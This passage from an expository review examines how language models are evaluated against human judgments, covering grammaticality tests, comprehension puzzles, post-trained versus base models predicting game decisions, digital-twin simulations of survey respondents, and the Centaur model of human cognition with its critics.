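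Leivada and colleagues replied that the people had judged single sentences, so a fair test of the models should use single sentences too. If probability tracks grammar, a probability cut-off should separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. The best cut-off they found classified only 58% to 60% of the sentences correctly, about as many as the models had got right when asked.

Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, explain why one should not expect such a cut-off. In their theory, a sentence's probability depends on how likely anyone is to want to express its message, and on whether they make an error in doing so. Let ε be the chance of an error and K the number of different errors that a speaker could make. Then, approximately,

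P(correct sentence) = P(message) × (1 − ε)

P(sentence with one error) = P(message) × (1 − ε) × ε / K

Within a minimal pair the message is the same, so it cancels out, and the correct sentence is K/ε times as likely as the faulty one. Between unrelated sentences it does not cancel. Suppose that K/ε is 100, and compare a common message with a rare one:

| | Correct sentence | Sentence with one error |
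|---|---|---|
| Common message | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 100 million |
| Rare message | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 100 billion |

In both rows, the correct sentence is much more likely than the faulty one. But the faulty sentence in the first row is ten times as likely as the correct one in the second, so no single probability cut-off can classify all four correctly. Real models behave like this. GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, gave "The moon emerge" a higher probability than "The moons emerge", presumably because people rarely write about several moons. Tests on 280,000 pairs of sentences in English and Chinese also supported the theory's predictions.

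This answers the critics' argument based on the cut-off, but it does not answer their other point, that people can judge a sentence without seeing it paired with another.

In *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language*, Leivada, Montero and colleagues (2025) then tried pairs that differ in other ways. In one sentence, John is craving a glass of "cold water". The researchers changed the ending to "water cold", which is ungrammatical, to "cold tears", which is grammatical but strange, and to "cold laptops", which makes no sense. They expected the ungrammatical endings to raise surprisal the most. Across the eight models, the strange endings raised it about as much as the ungrammatical ones, and the senseless endings raised it more.

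Hu and colleagues' theory would predict this too, since hardly anyone wants to talk about a glass of laptops. The two sides' data are easier to reconcile than their conclusions. A gap in probability shows that a model treats two sentences differently, but a researcher can attribute the gap to grammar only if they already know that the sentences differ in nothing else. Whoever wrote the pair decided which sentence was ungrammatical. Minimal pairs are therefore good evidence that a model has learned a particular regularity of English, but showing that it can tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones requires a test with single sentences, like the one ChatGPT-4 took.

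### Whether people can look back

A comparison with people also depends on how researchers test the people. In *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well as humans*, Goldberg, Rakshit and colleagues (2025) repeated a test that Dentella and colleagues had used in 2024 to argue that models understand simple statements less well than people. In one puzzle, Mary kisses Cleo and Alice, and the question is whether anyone kissed Mary. Half of Goldberg and colleagues' 120 participants saw the statement and the question on one page, and the other half saw the question only after the statement had disappeared.

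People who could reread the statement got 85.2% of the puzzles right, and those who could not got 73.0%. GPT-4, at 81%, and the open model Falcon-180B-Chat, at 76%, scored between the two groups. OpenAI's later model o1 solved every puzzle. Meta's Llama 2 70B also got every puzzle right by a different measure, giving the right answer a higher probability than the wrong one each time.

Goldberg and colleagues consider the test without rereading more natural, because people mostly reread when they have failed to understand. This is a fair argument about everyday comprehension. But a model still has the whole statement in its input when it answers, so people who cannot look back are at a disadvantage. It seems fairer to let people reread when comparing how well they and models solve the puzzles.

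The answer key for these puzzles is also a sound guide to what strictly follows from a statement, but a poor guide to what a listener would infer. For the question about Mary, it accepts only "no", because the statement mentions nobody who kissed her. Yet 40% of the puzzles ask about things that people usually do to each other, such as kissing, hugging and greeting, and many readers will assume that somebody kissed Mary back. Both people and the weakest models, Google's Bard and Gemini, made more errors on those puzzles.

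Readers can weigh such differences only if evaluators report them. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI models in chemistry and biology, calls for evaluators to report how many people took part, how they were recruited, what qualifications and resources they had, and how their test differed from the model's. Reporting these details for TruthfulQA would make clear that its 94% came from one person with a web browser.

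### Asking for one standard or the other

Goldberg and colleagues also asked their participants to rate seven sentences from the 2024 study on a scale from 1 (ungrammatical) to 7 (grammatical). That study had stipulated the right verdicts without asking anyone. Five of the sentences show how far apart the two standards can be:

| Sentence | Stipulated verdict | People's average rating |
|---|---|---|
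| Fish fishermen catch eat worms. | Grammatical | 2.19 |
| The patient the nurse the clinic had hired admitted met Jack. | Grammatical | 1.44 |
| The doctor the nurse the clinic had hired met Jack. | Ungrammatical | 1.71 |
| The key to the drawers are on the table. | Ungrammatical | 4.71 |
| More people have been to Russia than I have. | Ungrammatical | 4.85 |

The paper counts six sentences on which people disagreed with the stipulated verdict, but five is the better count. One of the six was stipulated to be ungrammatical, and its average rating was 3.76, below the scale's midpoint of 4, which agrees with that verdict.

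People's answers differed from the answer key for different reasons. The sentence about the patient follows the rules, but most readers lose track of who did what. In the sentence about the key, the plural "drawers" next to the verb hides an error that many speakers would admit if someone pointed it out. Speakers who accept "Gary still perhaps drives to work" might well keep their answer. An evaluator could separate these cases by explaining the rule and asking again. In Dentella and colleagues' 2023 experiment, people's accuracy rose as they saw the same sentences again, which suggests that some of their first answers were mistakes by their own standards.

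Goldberg and colleagues then gave OpenAI's GPT-4o seven new sentences with the same structures. Given the same instructions as people, it rated five of the seven on the same side of the scale as they did. When the researchers asked for the ratings that professional linguists would give, it matched the stipulated verdicts on five of the seven. Its rating for the sentence modelled on the one about fish rose from 3 under the first prompt to 7 under the second. A model that scores badly against either set of answers may therefore be able to produce those answers but have applied the other standard, so an evaluator should state in the prompt which one applies.

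As in the guessing game, the right standard depends on what the model is for. *Language models and psychological sciences* notes that about a fifth of people think 400 is "more even" than 798. A homework helper shouldn't agree with them, but a simulation of the public should include some people who do.

A high score on answers checked against the facts, or against linguists' rules, supports the claim that a model is right by that standard, with no need for a human comparison. The claim that a model is better than people also requires results from people who took the same test under stated conditions. The claim that it is human-like requires its answers to match people's question by question, including their wrong answers. A model that is far more accurate than people cannot meet that requirement.

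Resembling people on one task is also weak evidence that a model will resemble them on another. *Cross-linguistic patterns of cognitive biases in large language models* compares ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini with people in English, Hebrew and Russian. When the models estimated how common certain words are, they showed signs of the human tendency to overestimate how common something is when it comes to mind easily. On a logic task in which people tend to look only for evidence that confirms a rule, the models were more accurate than people in all but one condition. A model that doesn't resemble people may still be competent. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) warns against assuming that a real ability has to work the way it does in humans.

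## When the aim is to predict what people do

Some researchers and companies now use language models in place of survey respondents and experimental subjects. For this use, the ground truth includes the mistakes people usually make.

Suppose a light flashes red 70% of the time and green 30% of the time, in random order. People earn money for guessing the next colour. Always guessing red is right 70% of the time, but many people guess red on about 70% of the flashes and green on the rest. This is called probability matching, and it is right only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, gave six models a task of this kind. Each model was given real people's answers to hundreds of other questions and asked to respond as those people would. All six models chose the best strategy, but only 30% of the people had.

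The models lacked other human biases too. People tend to give a higher estimate of the number of African countries if a high number is mentioned first. Three of the models gave the correct number, 54, about 93% of the time or more. In a scenario about a vaccine, roughly 45% of people typically refuse it, but five of the models refused it less than 10% of the time. The models reproduced between 5 and 11 of the 16 such effects in the human data. An evaluator who looked only at their overall accuracy, 68% to 72%, would not have noticed how many of their errors came from answering more sensibly than people do.

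### Before and after post-training

Post-training, the further training on instructions and human preferences that turns a base model into a chatbot, may be part of the cause. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared 120 pairs of models, each a base model and a post-trained version from the same organisation. The models predicted 10,050 decisions that people had made in games, most of which ran over several rounds. In bargaining, two players take turns proposing how to split a sum that loses value each round. In persuasion, a seller who profits from every sale tells a buyer whether the product is good. In negotiation, the players haggle over a price. The other games, each played for ten rounds, were the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither does, and a coordination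 game called Battle of the Sexes.

The researchers did not ask the models to write anything. They gave each model the rules and the record of the game up to a person's decision, stopped just before the word that states the decision, and read off the probability that the model gave to each possible word. For a choice between accepting and rejecting an offer,

predicted chance of acceptance = P("accept") / (P("accept") + P("reject"))

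If a model gives "accept" a probability of 0.54 and "reject" 0.36, with the remaining 0.10 spread over other words, the prediction is 0.54 / 0.90 = 60%. Shapira and colleagues then correlated the predictions with what people did (1 for accepting, 0 for rejecting), and the model with the higher correlation won the comparison. They left out a pair if either model put less than 80% of its probability on the decision words, or if neither model's correlation reached 0.3. About half of the 480 possible comparisons in the repeated games remained:

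| Decisions | Base model predicted better | Post-trained model predicted better |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 75 | 4 |
| Persuasion | 32 | 4 |
| Negotiation | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and Battle of the Sexes | 81 | 13 |
| One-shot games | 14 | 57 |
| Choices between two lotteries | 28 | 62 |

In the repeated games, base models won 213 of 235 comparisons. Among models with at least 14 billion parameters, the base model's correlation was typically higher by 0.36 in bargaining and 0.43 in negotiation, but only by 0.11 in the last pair of repeated games. These correlations show which model better tracks when people accept and when they refuse, but not whether its probabilities are accurate. A model that puts every chance of acceptance 20 points too high has the same correlation as one that gets them all right.

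Chatbots normally receive text with special markers around each speaker's turn, so the prompt format might have favoured one side. In the main comparison, each model got its usual format. Base models still won by 5.0 to 1 when both got plain text, and by 5.3 to 1 when both got the chatbot format, which base models have never trained on. Shapira and colleagues also varied the wording of the prompt in bargaining and negotiation. Base models won 959 of 1,003 comparisons across ten versions, including 105 of 108 when the prompt asked the model to predict what a human would do. Confusion over whether to play well or predict a player therefore does not explain the post-trained models' losses.

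Shapira and colleagues attribute the pattern to a "normative bias". Raters in post-training reward answers they approve of, so the model learns to expect behaviour that people endorse, and it underestimates how often they bluff or retaliate. A standard result about this kind of training describes the shift:

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

where β sets how closely the new model must stay to the old one. Suppose that a base model gives a 60% chance to a cooperative move and 40% to a retaliatory one, that raters score cooperation one point higher, and that β is 0.5. The odds of cooperation rise by a factor of e², or 7.4, which takes its probability from 60% to 92%. If 40% of people really do retaliate, the base model was right.

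The reversal in one-shot games fits this account, because people who meet only once have nothing to retaliate for. The reversal also shows that post-training did not just damage the models, since damage should have made them worse everywhere. In the repeated games, post-trained models won more comparisons in the first round but lost heavily from the second round on. Their first-round lead was clear only in bargaining, at 61 to 32. In negotiation it was 39 to 33, which could easily be chance.

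"Normative" here covers both the game-theoretic equilibrium and the "cooperative, fair" conduct that raters are supposed to reward. In one-shot games, post-trained models' predictions were closer than base models' to the equilibrium, which correlated with people's choices at 0.62. The two standards conflict in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, where the equilibrium is betrayal, yet post-trained models outperformed base models on that type of game too. *Whose Norms?* (Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea, 2026) also found that the effect of post-training varied by model. It tested situations in which a local custom conflicts with someone's preference, such as whether to take off one's shoes at a host's home. Post-training made Llama and Qwen models more willing to allow the preference, and Mistral and DeepSeek models more inclined to insist on the custom.

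The experiments also don't exclude a simpler explanation. From the second round on, the record usually contains the same person's earlier decisions, and a base model is trained only to continue a text in keeping with what came before. It may be better at detecting that this player rejects low offers, without being better at predicting people in general. Removing the player's own past decisions from the record, while keeping the opponent's, would help to distinguish the two explanations.

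Post-trained models predict people's choices in one-shot games better than base models do, but that does not make them good simulations of people in those games. Zhang and Ma's results suggest that they can still be much more rational than the people they are supposed to predict.

### Average, distribution and individual

A simulation can match people's average answer, the distribution of their answers, or each individual's answer. Suppose half of a group answers 1 on a five-point scale and the other half answers 5. A simulation in which everyone answers 3 gets the average right but the distribution wrong. If half the simulated people answer 1 and half answer 5, the simulation gets both right, but it may have assigned the answers to the wrong people and so contain no information about any individual. Comparing averages and distributions would not reveal this.

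The individual level matters most for "digital twins", which are simulations of particular people. A language model is given a long record of one person's answers and must answer new questions as that person. Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Database Report*, published the main open dataset, Twin-2K-500. It covers 2,058 Americans who answered 500 questions about their personality, finances, reasoning and opinions, and took part in classic experiments on bias. The participants repeated the experiments two weeks after the third session, which provides a test-retest benchmark.

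*When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) checked the twins that came with the dataset, which run on OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, in 12 of these experiments. One was the framing problem, in which people choose between a safe and a risky response to a deadly disease. They tend to prefer the safe option when the question describes lives saved and the risky one when it describes the same outcomes as deaths. Each participant saw one version. The difference between the two groups' averages, divided by the typical spread within a group, was 0.76 for people and 0.94 for their twins.

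By that measure the twins did well. To see whether they knew anything about individuals, the researchers subtracted the group's average from each person's answer, did the same for the twins, and correlated what was left:

individual correlation = Corr(person − average of people in the same group, twin − average of twins in the same group)

Without the subtraction, people's and twins' answers would correlate just because both respond to the wording. For framing, the individual correlation was 0.003. A twin's answer was practically useless for predicting whether its human was more or less willing to take the risk than other people who had read the same text. A single question is a noisy measure of a person, which lowers such correlations, but noise can't explain a figure this small. Even if people's answers had a reliability of only 0.25, Spearman's correction for their noise would raise the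 correlation only to 0.006.

Success at one level was a poor guide to success at another:

| Experiment | Effect in people | Effect in twins | Individual correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framing | 0.76 | 0.94 | 0.003 |
| Anchoring (a number mentioned beforehand) | 0.93 | 0.12 | −0.008 |
| Base rates | 0.85 | 3.85 | 0.033 |
| Proportion dominance | 0.22 | −0.04 | 0.260 |

In the base-rate experiment, participants read that a man comes from a group with either 30 or 70 engineers, then judge how likely he is to be an engineer. The number had some effect on people's judgments, but its effect on the twins' was more than four times as large, probably because they used the number as a statistics textbook would recommend. The twins had their highest individual correlation in the experiment on proportion dominance, the tendency to be swayed more by percentages than by absolute numbers, although their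 average effect was slightly in the wrong direction.

The individual correlation also determines whether twins can replace some of the people in a study. A researcher can collect real answers from some participants, use them to correct the twins' average error, and add twins' answers for others. At best, this reduces the variance of the estimate by a fraction equal to the square of the correlation. A study with only 90% of its planned participants needs a 10% reduction to make up the loss, which requires a correlation of at least √0.10, or about 0.32. The highest of the 12 correlations was 0.26 and the median was 0.03, so these twins could not have made up for even a missing tenth of the sample. Twins that reproduce an effect can still be useful for trying out a questionnaire.

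Many of the 12 experiments have little to do with anything in the participants' profiles, so Wang and colleagues added a test that should have been easier. It used a study of how far American Democrats and Republicans overestimate each other's hostility, where a person's party matters directly. The individual correlations rose, reaching 0.22 for GPT-5.4, the best of six models. But Qwen3.8-27B came closer to people's average results, with a typical error of 15.8 points compared with GPT-5.4's 23.3. The better model therefore depends on whether a researcher needs to simulate individuals or averages.

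### Eight distortions

Park and colleagues, whose interviews with 1,052 Americans made simulated survey answers more accurate, also measured eight ways in which simulated groups tend to differ from real ones. The table compares simulations that had only demographic information with those that had each person's interview and survey answers:

| Measure | Demographics only | Interview and survey | People |
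|---|---|---|---|
| Error in average answers (standard deviations) | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Spread of answers, relative to people's | 0.70 | 0.87 | 1 |
| Distance from people's distribution (answer steps) | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Correlation between pairs of answers | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Variation along a single dimension | 43% | 24% | 14% |
| Correlation of attitudes with ideology | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
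| Size of experimental effects, relative to people's | 8.2 | 4.9 | 1 |
| Excess rationality in economic games | 0.042 | 0.043 | 0.013 |

In the fourth to sixth rows, the simulated people are too consistent. A real conservative may hold several liberal opinions, but a simulated one usually holds conservative opinions on every issue. Richer information roughly halved this and most of the other distortions, and it made the simulations more individual. With only demographics, a simulation gave the same answer as a generic simulation 75% of the time and as the actual person 61% of the time. With the interview and survey answers, it matched the generic simulation 64% of the time and the actual person 73% of the time.

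The remaining errors can still leave an experiment with too few participants, because the number it needs is inversely proportional to the square of the effect size. A researcher who planned a study from simulated effects 4.9 times too large would recruit only about 1/24 of the people needed. The simulations were much better at ranking the effects, with a correlation of 0.92 between simulated and real sizes, although that figure comes from only five experiments.

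Richer information reduced every distortion except excess rationality, the simulated players' tendency to favour whatever earns the most. Interviews and surveys even made the simulations slightly worse at predicting individual choices in the games, with correlations of 0.45 to 0.50, compared with 0.56 for demographics alone. Fine-tuning a model on other participants' choices replaced the excess selfishness with excess generosity. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews reveal the values people express, which are a poor guide to how they act when money is at stake. That may be right, but people's choices in these games are consistent, with a retest correlation of 0.90, so the simulations are missing a stable pattern.

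### Centaur and its critics

Another approach is to train a model on what people did in experiments. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) introduced Centaur, a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B fine-tuned on 10.7 million choices by more than 60,000 people in 160 psychological experiments. The researchers rewrote each participant's session as text and trained the model to predict only the participant's responses. In a gambling task, for example, the text records which slot machine the person chose each time and how many points they won or lost.

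Binz and colleagues held out a tenth of the participants for testing. They scored predictions by the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to each person's actual choice, so lower is better. Centaur averaged 0.44, existing psychological models built for the specific tasks averaged 0.56, and Llama without the extra training averaged 0.58. These scores correspond to typical probabilities of 64%, 57% and 56% for the actual choice. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment. It also beat its rivals when the researchers changed the story around a task from spaceships to magic carpets, or added a third slot machine.

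Centaur is meant as both a step towards a theory of the mind and a tool for finding one. In one example, people chose between two products that several experts had rated. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 proposed that people count the positive ratings and, in a tie, follow the most reliable expert. Centaur predicted the choices better than this rule, so the researchers looked at the cases where Centaur was right and the rule was wrong. In all of them, people had chosen the product with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. The researchers then replaced the rule with a weighted mix of the two considerations, which produced a simple model that people can understand and that fits as well as Centaur.

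Critics accept that Centaur predicts well, but *Centaur: A model without a theory* argues that successful prediction is not explanation and that the model lacks the most basic limits of human thought. Science (2025) reported critics' complaints that it can recall far too many digits and respond with superhuman speed. Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, point out that a theory of memory rules some things out, such as memories that get easier to recall as time passes. Centaur could learn to predict people with such memories just as readily if its data contained them, so its success does not explain why real people's memories don't work that way.

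The same choices can also come from different processes. In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) gave other language models a description of one of Centaur's main tasks, without training them on it. For some of these models, the difference from Centaur's fit was not statistically significant. If models with and without training on human choices fit people about equally well, a good fit is weak evidence that either works the way people do.

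Centaur may ignore the task and extend patterns in the sequence of responses. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested it on the four tasks it had predicted best. When they deleted the instructions, Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four. When they deleted everything except the choices, it still beat them on two. When they replaced the instructions with an order to always answer "J", its predictions mostly stayed the same.

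The last test is less damaging than it looks, because a good predictor should disregard that order. The people in the data never saw it, and the record shows them pressing other keys. The test does show that Centaur cannot be relied on to simulate a person who receives unusual instructions. Centaur also did worse in every altered condition than with the original text, so it was using some of what Liu and Ding removed.

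Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, tested the suspicion more broadly. They trained 14 smaller models on Centaur's data and, in 27 experiments, replaced what participants saw and the feedback they received with generic placeholders, while leaving the choices in place. This destroyed 75.7% of what the models had learned and pushed them below chance, so the sequence of choices could not have been enough. (They started from base models partly because a 2026 study by Binz and others had found that post-training makes models match human behaviour less well, which agrees with Shapira and colleagues' results for repeated games.)

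Oh and Gobet do not regard such models as theories either. They propose using them to estimate an experiment's noise ceiling, and so how much a psychological theory could still improve. A model's score is only a lower bound on how much of people's behaviour is predictable, because a better model might predict more. The estimate is also limited to familiar kinds of experiment. All 14 models beat the best untrained model on the experiments they had trained on, but only three did so on new ones.

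Predicting the next choice is also easier than producing a whole session. When Centaur predicts, it is given the person's real choices up to that point, so a wrong prediction does not carry over into the next one. When it generates behaviour, it is given only its own earlier choices. Binz and colleagues tested generated behaviour in a gambling task and found that Centaur earned about as much as people did and explored unfamiliar options to a similar degree. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) examined the same task in more detail. People explore more when they have more choices ahead of them, and Centaur's generated behaviour did not show this, although its predictions were about as good as those of a specialised model. Both findings can be true, because sessions with similar totals can contain different patterns of choices.

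If the goal is only to forecast a familiar experiment, it hardly matters whether Centaur produces its answers by the same process people use. In a new situation, a shared process would be a reason to expect the model to keep matching people even where nobody has checked. Otherwise, the only good evidence is a test against people in that situation.

### Whose behaviour the data record

A model can only match the people in its reference data, and most of these datasets are narrow. Binz and colleagues acknowledge that Centaur's data lean strongly towards Western, educated and rich populations. Park and colleagues interviewed only American adults, in English. Twin-2K-500 comes from American users of Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for money. Toubia and colleagues sampled them to match the population by age, sex and ethnicity, but only 2,058 of the 2,509 people who completed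 the first session completed all four. The dataset therefore describes people willing to spend nearly two and a half hours on questionnaires for $37, who may well be more patient or more in need of money than other Americans.

The circumstances in which people were observed also matter. In Shapira and colleagues' repeated games, people played against language models. Players of the Prisoner's Dilemma and Battle of the Sexes knew this was possible, but players of the other games were not told. They were all reacting to the way a language model bargains, and people may retaliate more or less against each other.

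Opinions also change over time. Zhang and Ma had models simulate people who had answered surveys during the COVID-19 pandemic, and varied the date and the news in the prompt. For three of the four models, accuracy changed by no more than half a percentage point, even though the models usually recognised the dates. A simulation may therefore give much the same answers for different months, even if the public's answers changed.

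Data from more countries would help, but people within a country also differ. When Borah and colleagues asked people in five countries about situations where custom and preference conflict, participants agreed with each other least about situations set in their own country. This is presumably because people who know a custom well also know how often others ignore it. The models could match the majority's choice, but the correlation between their answers and how people divided was at most 0.24. A simulation that gives every Indian respondent the typical Indian answer would repeat, for a whole country, the mistake of giving everyone in a group the average answer.

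A newer problem is that online respondents can have a chatbot answer for them, which would make people look more like models. Suppose 30% of people choose the best strategy in the guessing task with the lights, and a fifth of the respondents hand the task to a chatbot that always chooses it. The measured share would then be 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 100% = 44%. A simulation that always picks the best strategy would match 44% of the respondents instead of 30%, even though it was no better at predicting people. Chatbots that repeat their answers would also raise test-retest agreement, and therefore the apparent ceiling.

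Removing respondents as suspicious because their answers are unusually consistent or correct risks excluding people who really do answer that way. Supervised sessions are safer but cost more. Data collected before chatbots became common avoid the problem, but they cannot show what people think now, and the results may be in the models' training data.
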